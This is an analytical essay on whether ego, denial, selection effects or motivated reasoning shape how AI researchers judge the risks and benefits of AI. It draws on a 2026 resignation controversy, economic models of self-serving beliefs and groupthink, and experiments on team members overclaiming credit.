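# Ego and motivated reasoning among technology workers, and their judgements of AI risk

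## The claim that ego distorts technology workers' judgement of AI

AI insiders, meaning people who build or research artificial intelligence for a living at a company or university, often make public judgements about how dangerous and how useful the technology will become. Governments and newspapers give those judgements weight because insiders know the systems best. But insiders also stake their careers, savings and self-respect on these systems. Outsiders have therefore suspected them both of overrating AI, because working on something momentous is flattering, and of underrating its dangers, because admitting them would be painful and expensive. The argument is sharpest over existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, because there are no past cases to check forecasts against.

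### The dispute of September and October 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two leading AI companies, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (superintelligence is AI far more capable than people). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that his argument was narrower than the slogan. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. He held that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He also argued that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

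Coxon anticipated the objection that such warnings were a marketing stunt. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers, if anything, tone down their wording for the press. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects posts from colleagues who agreed. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would not estimate the chance of literal extinction but found the pace terrifying. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that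 he would give up his equity for a 1% higher chance of surviving.

These posts support only a fairly narrow conclusion. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, a rebuttal by a long-standing critic of AI companies, grants that Coxon can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking, but calls other parts of his account speculative or outside his expertise. That seems right. A report that colleagues believe something is evidence about the colleagues, and those who replied in public were self-selected. The open letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, is somewhat broader evidence, though signing it did not commit anyone to a probability of extinction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*,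 counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement since 2023. A very similar post by Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days, a difference that is evidence about the audience but not about the risk.

Critics disagreed about what the warnings meant. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever executives believe, talk of extinction conveniently spares them from addressing harms already under way.

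The science writer Philip Ball made a more interesting charge because he took Coxon and Hubinger to be sincere. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) instead complained that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at his number, and that the scenario Coxon offered on television needed no inside knowledge. Three weeks later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he offered a psychological explanation. He wrote that Silicon Valley's companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations the rest of us cannot comprehend, so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". On this view, the myth leads them to conclude that AI must be terribly dangerous because geniuses made it.

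Ball's evidence is the industry's public rhetoric, which is a weak guide to anyone's private thoughts. His account also fits a little awkwardly with Hubinger's post. Hubinger heads a research team and writes that it has no plan and is not clearly on track to have one, which is not obviously a boast. A defender of Ball could answer that failing at the hardest problem in history is still a grand role. That may be so, but if boasts and confessions both count as signs of vanity, nothing an insider writes could count against the charge, and it would have to be tested some other way.

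### The opposite charge

The opposite complaint, that self-interest leads researchers to dismiss the dangers of AI, is older. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, surveys the reasons people give for dismissing these dangers and includes conflict of interest among the causes. He argues that a researcher whose career, funding, prestige and stock options depend on the unobstructed development of AI will find it very hard to accept that the product may be unsafe or need regulation. He quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. He also lists optimism bias, the tendency to think oneself at less risk than other people, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already thinks.

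Psychologists have described other habits that don't depend on vanity but would push a developer in the same direction. People overestimate how much control they have over events. They also grow fonder of things by being around them, which is worrying when someone who has spent two years with a system must decide whether it is safe to release. Teams, including software teams, tend to continue with a design they have spent years on even after it has started to fail.

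Pride can also produce denial. Yampolskiy borrows the risk researcher Seth Baum's point that a technology that could outperform human beings threatens people's sense of their own worth, and that for some this could be reason enough to reject the news that it is coming, even if the news is true. So the same ego that Ball blames for alarm could make an insider complacent when the threat is different. In 2009 a panel of experts convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion" and about large-scale loss of control. Those experts were presumably as vain as other people, but their vanity did not make them alarmed. AI systems were also much weaker then, so the panel may simply have been responding to the evidence available.

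Yampolskiy infers bias from the existence of a stake; he does not measure it. His own field, AI safety, depends for attention and money on people taking the danger seriously, so the inference would apply to him as well. (Whether a stake entitles anyone to dismiss an argument is a separate matter.)

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025, gives a rough idea of how often people make either charge when they argue about AI. The study covers episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show with many guests from AI, from April 2018 to March 2026. The researchers used language models to extract what each guest said about AI's risks and break it into conclusions, each with the chain of premises behind it. They then used the models to group chains that contained the same causal explanation. On existential risk, this yielded 209 conclusions,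 of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

Six chains, from six speakers, fall under complacency and denial. In these, researchers and institutions engage in motivated thinking or self-censorship because the risks are unsettling, and development continues without adequate safeguards. Only one chain, from one speaker, is close to the charge of self-importance. In it, eminent scientists are used to being the smartest people around, cleverer machines threaten their status, and this anxiety influences the talk of extinction. This chain describes wounded pride, whereas the claim that builders exaggerate the importance of what they build has no entry of its own among the 70 causal stories about existential risk. The most common story, in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity, has 14 chains from 12 speakers.

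The count of six against one is weak evidence. The denial group also includes plain complacency, so fewer than six speakers may have alleged a motive. Guests who build AI are also unlikely to accuse themselves of vanity in front of a host, and the people who make that accusation mostly write for magazines. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why anyone argues as they do, but they found that speakers from industry were less likely to be pessimistic about AI, which counts somewhat against the view that ego mainly produces alarm.

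On their map, about 40% of the root disputes between optimists and pessimists over existential risk concern what causes what, 26% concern forecasts, and only 19% concern present facts. The corpus includes Yampolskiy himself, and the study compares his argument with that of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a rogue one, and whether the history of technological countermeasures applies to a mistake that allows no second chance. Neither man's motives are part of the comparison. Still, evidence constrains people least when they forecast or guess at causes, so wishful thinking can influence those judgements most.

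### What motivated reasoning is

The standard account comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who observed in 1990 that people more readily reach the conclusions they would like to reach. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews the research since. Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, the wish to be right whatever the answer, from directional goals, the wish for a particular answer. A person can care a great deal about both, so evidence that insiders try hard to be accurate does not show that their judgement is undistorted. Motivated reasoning, in the usual narrow sense, occurs when the directional goal prevails and affects which evidence a person seeks, believes or remembers.

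Lying, hype, plain error and conflicts of interest can all look like motivated reasoning from outside. Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells friends that the systems she works on have a one in five chance of ending in catastrophe. If she privately thinks the chance is one in a hundred, she is lying. If her company's marketing staff repeat the figure because it makes the product sound powerful, that is hype, whether or not she believes it. If she reached the figure by extrapolating too far from a short trend, and would make the same mistake about rainfall, it is a plain error, which she will probably correct once somebody points it out. If she owns shares whose value depends on what people think of AI, she has a conflict of interest, which could bias her judgement whether or not it has done so. Her estimate is motivated reasoning only if she wants AI to be momentous and that desire affects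 how she weighs the evidence. For example, she reads a frightening test result twice, looks for flaws in a reassuring one, and then sincerely reports one in five. If she had wanted to feel blameless instead, she could have looked for flaws in the frightening result, dwelt on the reassuring one, and arrived at one in a thousand.

Both sides in September therefore overestimated how much sincerity could settle. Coxon and his colleagues were answering the charge of marketing. A resignation is a fair answer to that charge because the person gives something up, but it does not answer the charge that they believe what they would like to believe.

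The engineer may be motivated by money or by self-respect. Kunda allowed for either, and for lesser motives such as saving effort. Some psychologists suspect that most of these motives stem from identity. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy. She may resist the news less because it spoils her enjoyment than because drinking coffee is part of who she is. If that holds generally, a salary would bias an engineer mainly to the extent that building AI has become part of her identity, and the claim that pay distorts her judgement would be largely the same as the claim that ego does. But Hutmacher and colleagues consider the question open, partly because similar biases appear in abstract learning tasks that don't involve anyone's identity.

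Several related terms describe what such wishes can produce. Self-enhancement is the tendency to judge oneself, or one's own group or work, more favourably than the evidence warrants. Overclaiming is the narrower tendency to take more credit for a joint result than one's contribution warrants. In a heroic narrative, the teller or the teller's group has a decisive part in saving or transforming the world. In self-persuasion, arguing comes before belief, as when the engineer has to defend her company's position on a conference panel and comes to believe it as a result.

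Motivated reasoning is hard to tell apart from ordinary thinking, and Hutmacher and colleagues count this among the field's unsolved problems. Calling a judgement biased requires some idea of what an unbiased one would look like, and nobody has an agreed standard for judgements about extinction by AI. Suppose an engineer concluded years ago, on decent grounds, that AI is dangerous. She would sensibly demand stronger evidence from a reassuring study than from an alarming one, but an observer could not easily distinguish her from a colleague who does the same out of self-importance.

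### How large an effect, and whether it is good or bad

The complaint that insiders "overrate AI" does not distinguish how large an effect they expect from whether they expect it to be good or bad. Suppose an engineer assigns probability *D* to catastrophe, *B* to enormous benefit, and the rest to something more ordinary. Then *D* + *B* is the probability she gives to a very large effect, and the balance between *D* and *B* shows whether she expects that effect to be bad or good.

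The distinction matters because the two biases can cancel out in her estimate of danger while both inflate her estimate of benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fair reading of the evidence gives *D* = 10% and *B* = 20%. Self-importance alone might double both, to 20% and 40%. A wish to feel blameless alone might move half of the danger over to the benefit, giving 5% and 25%. With both biases, *D* doubles to 20% and then halves back to 10%, while *B* rises to 40% and then to 50%. Someone who asked her only about danger would think she was well calibrated and miss the bias in her estimate of benefit.

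Ball also sees this in optimistic forecasts. He pairs the extinction warnings with an equally sweeping prediction by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. Ball says this prediction leaves actual drug developers staring into the distance.

### Four explanations and what they predict

There are four competing explanations of how insiders judge AI. According to the self-importance hypothesis, ego leads them to overrate AI's effects, both dangers and benefits. According to the denial hypothesis, pay, career and self-respect lead them to underrate the dangers and overrate the benefits. The own-project exemption is a pattern in which insiders rate AI's dangers high in general but low for their own company or project. According to the selection explanation, insiders differ from outsiders because of who chooses the field, and working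 in it has little effect on their judgement. In the table, "too high" and "too low" are relative to the judgement of an equally well-informed person with no stake. Such people are scarce, which is a large part of why it is difficult to tell whether insiders' judgements are distorted.

| Explanation | Danger of AI in general | Benefit of AI | The insider's own employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-importance hypothesis | Too high | Too high | Plays a decisive part, for good or ill |
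| Denial hypothesis | Too low | Too high | Safer and more useful than it is |
| Own-project exemption | High | No clear prediction | Much safer than its competitors |
| Selection explanation | Unlike outsiders' ratings before the first day at work, and steady afterwards | The same | Favourable from the start, since people tend to join companies they trust |

Unlike the other explanations, the selection explanation predicts that a difference in views exists before people are hired, but it doesn't predict the direction of that difference. For example, a company that attracts people worried about AI will have worried staff. Testing this explanation would require knowing what engineers thought as students.

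The explanations can also combine. Suppose an engineer thinks AI is terribly dangerous, concludes that careful people should therefore build it first, and counts herself among them. She fits both the self-importance hypothesis and the own-project exemption, and she also has a heroic narrative. All four explanations could be wrong, however, since insiders may rate the danger high simply because they have seen more of it than anyone else.

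The events of September don't fit any of the rows cleanly. Coxon condemned both of his employers by name, which is evidence against the own-project exemption in his case, though he was already leaving. Hubinger gave a high estimate of the overall danger and gave his own company some credit for effort, then conceded that it had no plan. Industry speakers on the podcast were less pessimistic, which is consistent with the denial hypothesis, but equally consistent with selection if optimists are more likely to go into industry.

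## Models of flattering beliefs, and of the same pattern without ego

The self-importance and denial hypotheses both assume that people get something from a belief besides accuracy, such as comfort. Several economists have modelled this assumption mathematically, which requires them to specify how much the comfort is worth to a person, what the person loses by it, and when they would give it up. Others have shown that people who care only about being right can end up with similar overestimates.

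### The comfort of a belief and the cost of acting on it

In standard economic theory, people have no reason to deceive themselves, because information can help them choose and they can ignore it if it doesn't. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) adds the assumption that people enjoy or dread now what they expect to happen later. An engineer who believes that her company's shares will make her rich is happier this year, whatever the shares do afterwards. But she also saves as if the belief were true, which leaves her worse off if it is false. The paper defines "optimal expectations" as the beliefs that give a person the most well-being on average over her life, counting both the pleasure of looking forward and what actually happens.

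Their main result is that a little optimism usually leaves a person better off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer overestimates her company's chance of success by *b* percentage points. She gains one unit of comfort per point and loses *b*²/20 units in total through worse decisions. At one point, she gains 1 and loses 0.05. At ten points she gains 10 and loses 5, which is the best she can do, and at twenty points the loss equals the gain. The loss starts small because she begins from the best possible decision, and small departures from it do little harm. For example, holding slightly too many shares is nearly as good as holding the right number.

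People don't do this calculation consciously. Brunnermeier and Parker suppose that they begin with a hopeful view and think harder about it when a mistake would have serious consequences. Their model also rules out believing in the impossible, so a woman can overrate her chance of winning a lottery only if she has a ticket.

An engineer who wrongly thinks her code will run finds out the next day, but one who wrongly thinks the chance of human extinction is one in a thousand may see little change in her own life, since one employee's opinion rarely decides what the industry does. In *Mindful Economics*, a survey of this literature, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) note that wishes distort beliefs more easily when the individual suffers little from being wrong. Their usual example is voting, although they add that political convictions also have social uses. In *Wishful Thinking*, a related model,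 a belief becomes harder to keep as the evidence against it grows. That restraint is also weak for extinction, since so little evidence could refute a forecast in either direction.

These models don't obviously support the charge that ego makes insiders alarmist. Few people enjoy the prospect of extinction, so a model in which people only savour or dread the future predicts denial. Bénabou and Tirole also allow for beliefs about oneself, since it is pleasant to think that one is clever and good, so pride can also influence what people believe. But dread can outweigh pride. Suppose an engineer gets one unit of pride from each percentage point of probability she gives to AI having a very large effect, whether good or bad. Each point on enormous benefit also gives her one unit of hope, and each point on catastrophe gives her two units of dread. Raising her estimate of the benefit by a point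 then leaves her two units better off, while raising her estimate of the danger by a point leaves her one unit worse off. She will therefore exaggerate the benefit and play down the danger, despite her pride.

She would become an alarmist out of vanity only if she felt less dread, perhaps because she thought her own team could prevent the catastrophe. The flattering belief would then be that the danger is real and she is one of the heroes who can prevent it. Ball's accusation seems to depend on something like this, and it is a better fit for people who say that only they can build AI safely than for people who say that nobody has a plan.

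The direction of the bias can also depend on what a person has bet on. Brunnermeier and Parker model a market in which everyone has the same tastes and information, and a risky asset has a 75% chance of doing well. At the price where supply equals demand, 78% of investors put the chance at 82% and buy, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against the asset. Both groups err in favour of their own bet, so the pessimists are as self-serving as the optimists. An engineer with shares and a safety researcher whose standing depends on the danger could disagree for the same reason. Temperament may matter too. In *Priors and Desires*, Mayraz (2008) models beliefs that depend directly on what is at stake, including those of pessimists, who find an outcome more likely if it would be worse for them. Such a person could overrate the dangers of AI even if pride played no part.

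Bénabou and Tirole suggest ways to recognise motivated beliefs. Such beliefs lean towards what the person would like to be true, whereas mechanical errors need not. People also defend them with anger, which makes little sense if they only want to be right, since they would then always welcome more evidence. Intelligence gives limited protection. Bénabou and Tirole cite work by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people who scored high on tests of reflection and numeracy reasoned better than others about neutral questions, but were more prone to self-serving errors on charged ones such as climate change and gun control. The technical skill of AI insiders is therefore a better reason to trust their account of how a system works than their view of whether they should be building it.

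### How one person's denial encourages other people's

Engineers work in companies, and what their colleagues believe affects what it is comfortable for them to believe. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models a group engaged in a joint project. Each member chooses whether to work on it (*e* = 1) or not (*e* = 0), at a personal cost *c*, and later receives

*U* = *θ* [*αe* + (1 − *α*)*ē*],

where *ē* is the average effort of everyone else. The value of the project is *θ*, which is high (*θ*H) if the news about it is good and low (*θ*L) if the news is bad. The share of a member's outcome that depends on her own work is *α*, so 1 − *α* measures how far her fate is in other people's hands. A further number, *s*, is how strongly she feels hope or dread about the outcome while she waits.

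All the members see the same news before they decide whether to work. If it is bad, each can face it or ignore it. Ignoring it may mean explaining it away, or not thinking about it until they have mostly forgotten it. Those who face bad news stop working, and those who ignore it carry on.

The staff of a hypothetical AI company start with good reason to think there is a 90% chance that their product is sound. If everyone works on it, each person gains 10 points when the product is sound and loses 10 when it is flawed, through lawsuits, layoffs and ruined reputations. Anyone who works also loses 1 point for doing so. Only a fifth of each person's outcome depends on her own work (*α* = 0.2), and every point she expects to gain or lose later gives her a quarter of a point of hope or dread now (*s* = 0.25). The example uses invented numbers and leaves out discounting and any effort it takes to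 ignore things. Then the test team circulates a report showing that the product is flawed.

Suppose first that everyone else faces the report and stops. If our engineer stops too, she gets 0. If she ignores the report, she loses 1 point for her work and eventually 2 more, her fifth of the damage. Looking forward to 10 points that will never arrive gives her 2.5. Her total is −0.5, so she does better to face the report.

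Now suppose everyone else ignores the report. If she faces it, she stops, but she still loses 8 points because of her colleagues' work, and another 2 from dreading that loss in the meantime. If she joins them, she loses 1 point and eventually another 10, but until then she is cheerful because she expects about 8 points on average, and that expectation is worth 2 to her now. She expects 8 rather than 10 because people who habitually ignore warnings can't be sure there was no warning. She ends up with −9 if she ignores the report and −10 if she faces it.

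| | Colleagues face the report | Colleagues ignore the report |
|---|---|---|
| She faces it | 0 | −10 |
| She ignores it | −0.5 | −9 |

So the company can settle into a state where everyone faces the report or one where everyone ignores it. They would all be far better off facing it, but once the others have ignored it, no one gains by facing it alone. Their denial makes the truth more painful to face, because it now includes the damage they are about to do. Bénabou calls this Mutually Assured Delusion.

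The sign of *θ*L decides whether denial spreads. If carrying on with a flawed project does harm, so that *θ*L is below zero, each person's denial makes denial more attractive to the others. For both states to be able to sustain themselves, a stronger condition must hold, where *q* is the chance of good news:

(1 − *q*)(*θ*H − *θ*L) < (1 − *α*)(−*θ*L).

The right-hand side is the harm that other people's delusions do to each member. The left-hand side reflects how much she would wish to believe in the project regardless of what the others did. In the example the two sides are 8 and 2, so the condition holds easily. Sensitivity to hope and dread must also fall in a middle range, which here is about 0.19 to 0.30. Less sensitive staff would always face the report, and more sensitive staff would ignore it even if everyone else was honest.

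The model predicts realism when people don't care much about the waiting period, or when their fates are not closely tied. In the example, if colleagues account for less than a fifth of each person's outcome, the company no longer has two states it could settle into, and staff with the same feelings would face the report. Denial also stops spreading if the flawed product is merely disappointing. If the product is still worth 2 points when everyone works on it, an employee who habitually ignores warnings gains about 1.7 points from doing so while her colleagues are realistic, but only 1.3 once they ignore the warning too. The gain shrinks because their work makes the bad news less bad. Bénabou calls this kind of shared optimism "group morale", and it can leave a team better off.

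A more frightening report may not persuade people to stop ignoring it. If the flawed product loses everyone 30 points instead of 10, an employee surrounded by denial gets −30 by facing the report and −29.5 by ignoring it. Ignoring it still leaves the employee better off, though by half as much as before. Bénabou finds that when people depend on one another even more closely, worse news can push a previously realistic group into denial.

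Each person in the example loses an average of 1.35 points across good and bad products by habitually ignoring warnings. A third of that loss comes from the good products, since people who suppress bad news can't fully enjoy good news. The staff would therefore have reason to agree in advance to protect whistleblowers. Once they have put their work into a flawed product, however, they might refuse to listen, since they can't take the work back and the news would only spoil their hopes. Bénabou also extends the model to hierarchies. If a manager's mistakes can lead to the staff losing their jobs, but the staff's mistakes can do little harm to the manager, the staff will tend to adopt the manager's attitude to bad news and have little influence on it.

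The enterprises Bénabou considers most at risk use new and complex technology, usually make money, occasionally go disastrously wrong, and employ people who can't easily leave. AI companies match much of that description. An engineer can change employers, but her professional reputation and her unsold shares may still depend on the one she left. Bénabou's account applies less well to extinction. Resigning wouldn't help anyone escape a catastrophe that reaches everyone, but people who never worked in AI couldn't escape it either, so the shared danger gives no reason to expect more denial from insiders than from the public.

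The model also leaves out people who see the danger and carry on working. Coxon described his colleagues this way, saying they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. Such people have an incentive problem and may hold no false beliefs. Bénabou wrote in 2013 that there was still no formal study of motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm. He relied on case studies and official inquiries, such as those into the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, which show that warnings went unheeded but can't easily show why.

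### The same overestimates without any ego

Van den Steen's *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004) models people who want only to choose well, without assuming that they enjoy holding optimistic beliefs. They start with different opinions about which actions are likely to succeed, and each person picks the action that looks best to them. Each is therefore more likely to have overestimated the chosen action's chances than to have underestimated them.

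The effect can be large when people choose careers. Suppose 1,000 people estimate how important a field will be, on a scale where the true value is 50. Their errors average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of the estimates are within 10 points of the truth. Only the 100 people with the highest estimates, those above about 63, join the field. Their average estimate is about 68, while the average among the 900 who stay out is about 48. A critic who surveyed both groups would find a gap of nearly 20 points and might well attribute it to self-importance, even though everyone had tried honestly to answer the same question.

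By the same arithmetic, a safety team that recruits people worried about catastrophe will overrate the danger. The own-project exemption can arise in this way too. Suppose five companies are equally careful, each with a true safety score of 50, and engineers' errors in judging each company again have a standard deviation of 10. Every engineer joins the company that looks safest to her. On average, engineers at all five companies will rate their own employer at about 62 and its four rivals at about 47 each, even if none of them is loyal or proud.

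Overclaiming has a similar explanation. *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002) shows that when two partners start from different assumptions, their estimates of their own contributions will often add up to more than 100%. Each chose an approach he tends to overrate, so each gives himself too much credit for the result. For the same reason, people will attribute their successes to skill and their failures to bad luck more than an outsider would. *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents* (Van den Steen, 2011) extends the argument to certainty. People give extra weight to information whose precision they overestimate, so their final estimates seem more precise to them than they are, and this tends to get worse as they collect more data.

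Most people in a group can think themselves better than average without being vain. Suppose half of all drivers are safe and never have accidents, and half of the unsafe drivers have one this year. The three-quarters of drivers who had no accident can each reasonably put their chance of being safe at two in three, above the average of one in two. Lemoine (2025) shows that rational people learning about their own ability can end up overconfident or underconfident on average, depending on how predictable the results of their efforts are. So a finding that technology workers overrate themselves would not by itself show that ego is responsible.

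### Shared and differing priors

Whether the 100 people who joined the field could have corrected their estimates depends on why the 1,000 people disagreed. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence. Suppose everyone has the same prior, fields vary in importance around an average of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and people's estimates differ only because they read different articles. Luck in what people read then accounts for as much of the spread in estimates as real differences between fields do, so a careful person would move her estimate halfway back to 50. This would lower the joiners' average from 68 to 59. If they knew that fields hardly vary in importance, they would move their estimates almost all the way to 50.

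The remaining nine points disappear if people compare their estimates. The average of 1,000 independent estimates will almost certainly be within a point of the truth, and anyone who holds the common prior must accept that this average is much better evidence than her own reading.

People can overrate one field by nine points without overrating fields in general, even if they never share their estimates. Suppose they join any field they first rated above 63. A field that is really worth 70 will attract about three-quarters of them. After correction, those who join will value it at about 62 on average, eight points too low. Across all fields, the overestimates and underestimates of those who join cancel out.

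If the disagreement comes from different priors, none of this has to happen. One person may assume that new technologies usually transform societies, while another assumes that they usually disappoint, and neither assumption comes from bad information. When the first person finds out that 900 people disagree with her, she learns about their assumptions and nothing about the field, so she can keep her 68 without contradicting her own assumptions. Van den Steen's models use differing priors for this reason. They may describe arguments about AI quite well, because so many of those arguments depend on which earlier technology is the right comparison.

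Direct evidence about the field would still bring the two sides' estimates together. If each joiner treats her prior as worth one observation, and then sees nine more that are just as informative and correct on average, the joiners' excess falls from almost 18 points to less than 2. That could happen within a month with daily feedback, but forecasts of extinction get very little feedback.

The economist Robin Hanson disputes that it is reasonable to keep one's prior in this way. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* sets out his argument, which is that people often know how arbitrary the source of a prior is. If genes make one sister more optimistic than the other, chance decided which of them got those genes, and optimism was no more appropriate for her than for her sister. Hanson concludes that she can't recognise this and go on trusting her optimism. An engineer who suspects that she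 joined an AI company because she has always been excitable about technology could apply the same reasoning to herself, and if Hanson is right, she should move her views towards those of the people who stayed out. Defenders of differing priors can reply that everybody's starting assumptions came from somewhere, including those of the people who stayed out.

### Observations that could tell the models apart

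A single survey of insiders and outsiders can show a 20-point gap but not when it opened. The most useful evidence would come from surveying the same people before they apply, soon after they join, and some years later. If selection is responsible, the people who will later join already give the field 68 points as students, and their estimates stay the same or move towards the truth as they learn. If ego or pay is responsible, their estimates change after they join, and keep changing as they acquire shares and a reputation to protect. Bénabou and Tirole expect that the more people have already invested in an asset, the harder they will find it to accept bad news about it.

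People also learn from their work, so a change in their views after joining would not be enough to prove bias. An engineer may become more worried about AI because she has seen a system behave badly. Following people who change employers would help. An engineer who moves from one AI company to a rival learns something about both, but that shouldn't make her old employer seem careless as soon as she no longer holds its shares. Selection explains her better opinion of the rival well if she formed it before applying, but if she formed it only after accepting the job, she has probably adjusted her beliefs to her position. A visa lottery that let some recruits take up their jobs and kept others out would provide better evidence still, because the two groups would have started with the same views.

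Researchers outside AI have already used chance in this way. Bénabou and Tirole describe a study by Rafael Di Tella and colleagues of land squatters, some of whom received legal title to their plots essentially at random. Those who received title came to hold more favourable beliefs about markets than neighbours who did not. Self-selection can't explain the difference, because the squatters did not choose whether they became owners. Owning land may have taught them something about markets, but it is hard to see why it should have changed their views on how important money is for happiness. In an experiment, Guy Mayraz randomly assigned people to be "farmers" or "bakers" and paid them to predict accurately the price at which they would later trade. Their forecasts still leaned towards the price that would suit them. Arguing for a side that somebody else has assigned can also change people's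 beliefs, which is the self-persuasion route.

In another test, David Eil and Justin Rao told people over several rounds whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen other participant on an IQ test. People adjusted their beliefs roughly as much as they should after good news and too little after bad news. Those who had come to expect a low rank would pay to avoid learning the exact one. According to Bénabou, the asymmetry vanished when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank didn't reflect on the person. This is good evidence that self-regard can distort how people learn, and Van den Steen's mechanism doesn't predict this pattern. But an IQ score is more personal than the future of a technology, and the experiment can't show how much of an insider's view of AI comes from self-regard.

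How people use their own money helps show whether they believe what they say. Managers who packaged mortgages before the 2008 crash were more likely than comparable outsiders to buy a house at the peak, which suggests that they believed in what they were selling. An AI executive who praises a product in public but sells company shares at every opportunity may not believe their own praise.

A change of chief executive would help to test Bénabou's account of hierarchies. Optimistic staff under an optimistic chief executive may have picked up their optimism from that person, or they may have chosen the company because they already agreed with its leader. If a new chief executive takes warnings more seriously, staff who picked up their optimism from the old one should become more realistic while staying in the same jobs. If staff instead chose the company for its outlook, those who stay should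 change their minds very little, and the company's views will shift mainly through departures and new hires.

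## Experiments on self-credit, heroic stories and assigned sides

Psychologists and economists have run experiments on ego and motivated reasoning, though none has randomly assigned people to careers in AI. Some asked members of a team how much of the work each had done. Others had people retell their lives as heroic stories, or told debaters which side to argue and then paid them for accurate beliefs. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers rather than AI developers, so the results show how such pressures can affect people in general, and roughly how strongly.

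### Why claimed shares add up to more than 100%

When two people do a job together, their shares add up to 100%. In 1979 Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly used this to detect overclaiming without knowing who had done what. They asked husbands and wives how much they each contributed to household activities such as shopping, child care and financial decisions. Schroeder (2017), in *Who's Really Doing the Work?*, puts the average total at 103%, or 51.5% per spouse. Spouses also overestimated their part in starting arguments and messing up the house, so they probably overclaimed because people notice and remember their own actions better than anyone else's, rather than out of vanity.

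Larger groups overclaim credit more. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) asked people who had co-written psychology articles, each with three to six authors, what percentage of the work they had personally done. The answers for each article added up to 140% on average. *Many hands make overlooked work*, by Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, then examined whether the excess grows with group size. In one of its studies, of MBA students in study groups (699 students, according to Medical Xpress (2016)), groups of eight or more claimed over 140% in total.

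This can happen in a team of ten whose members have each worked for ten hours, and so have each done 10% of the work. Suppose one member remembers all ten of her own hours but only 6.8 of each colleague's. She then counts 61 hours for her nine colleagues and 71 in total, so she credits herself with 14% of the work. If all ten members do the same, their claims add up to 140%. Each overestimates their own share by only four percentage points, and none of them needs to be boastful to do this.

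A couple who overlooked as much of each other's work would claim a combined 119%. The total would therefore grow with group size even if people were equally inattentive in every group, because members of larger groups have more colleagues to overlook.

The MBA students had not joined large or small groups at random, so something else about the large groups could have explained the result. Schroeder and her colleagues therefore randomly assigned 339 visitors at a Chicago science museum to teams of three or six. Each person squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter as many times as possible in a minute. Afterwards, the shares of the squeezes that members claimed for themselves added up to 104% in teams of three and 114% in teams of six. If everyone squeezed equally often, people in teams of three gave each teammate credit for about 94% of what that teammate did. Had people in teams of six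 given the same credit, their claims would have added up to only 105%. They instead credited each teammate with about 85%, so people in larger teams seem to overlook more of what each colleague does, as well as having more colleagues to overlook.

Pride is an unlikely explanation, because few people's self-respect depends on squeezing a handgrip. Van den Steen's explanation, that partners overrate an approach they chose themselves, is also unlikely to apply here, because the task offered almost no choice of approach.

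The same pattern appeared when 1,962 online volunteers recalled groups they had belonged to. Those who recalled a large group claimed shares that implied a total of 171%, compared with 141% for small groups. In a reanalysis of the journal authors, the total rose from 205% for teams of three to 261% for teams of six. Both of these totals are inflated because they assume that every author would claim as much as the first author, who usually does the most work. The effect of group size has been found repeatedly, but Caruso and Epley took part in both the 2006 research and the later studies, so this is less reassuring than independent replication.

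Reminding people about their colleagues reduces overclaiming. Chicago Booth's *Why teams overinflate their contributions* reports that participants claimed less credit if they had first listed the names of the others in their group. In an earlier study by Kenneth Savitsky and colleagues, Harvard students who had drawn pictures of their teammates claimed 107% of one task, compared with 143% among those who had not. Drawing teammates presumably doesn't make people less vain, so this is further evidence that much overclaiming comes from inattention. But Caruso and colleagues found that people who had done a lot of the work in cooperative groups became less keen to work with the same partners again after thinking about what the others did.

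Motives can still add to the excess. In Stein (2020), 264 people worked on a group task and then reported their contributions. Those trying to seem competent claimed more than those trying to seem warm. But they may have claimed more only to make an impression, without believing it.
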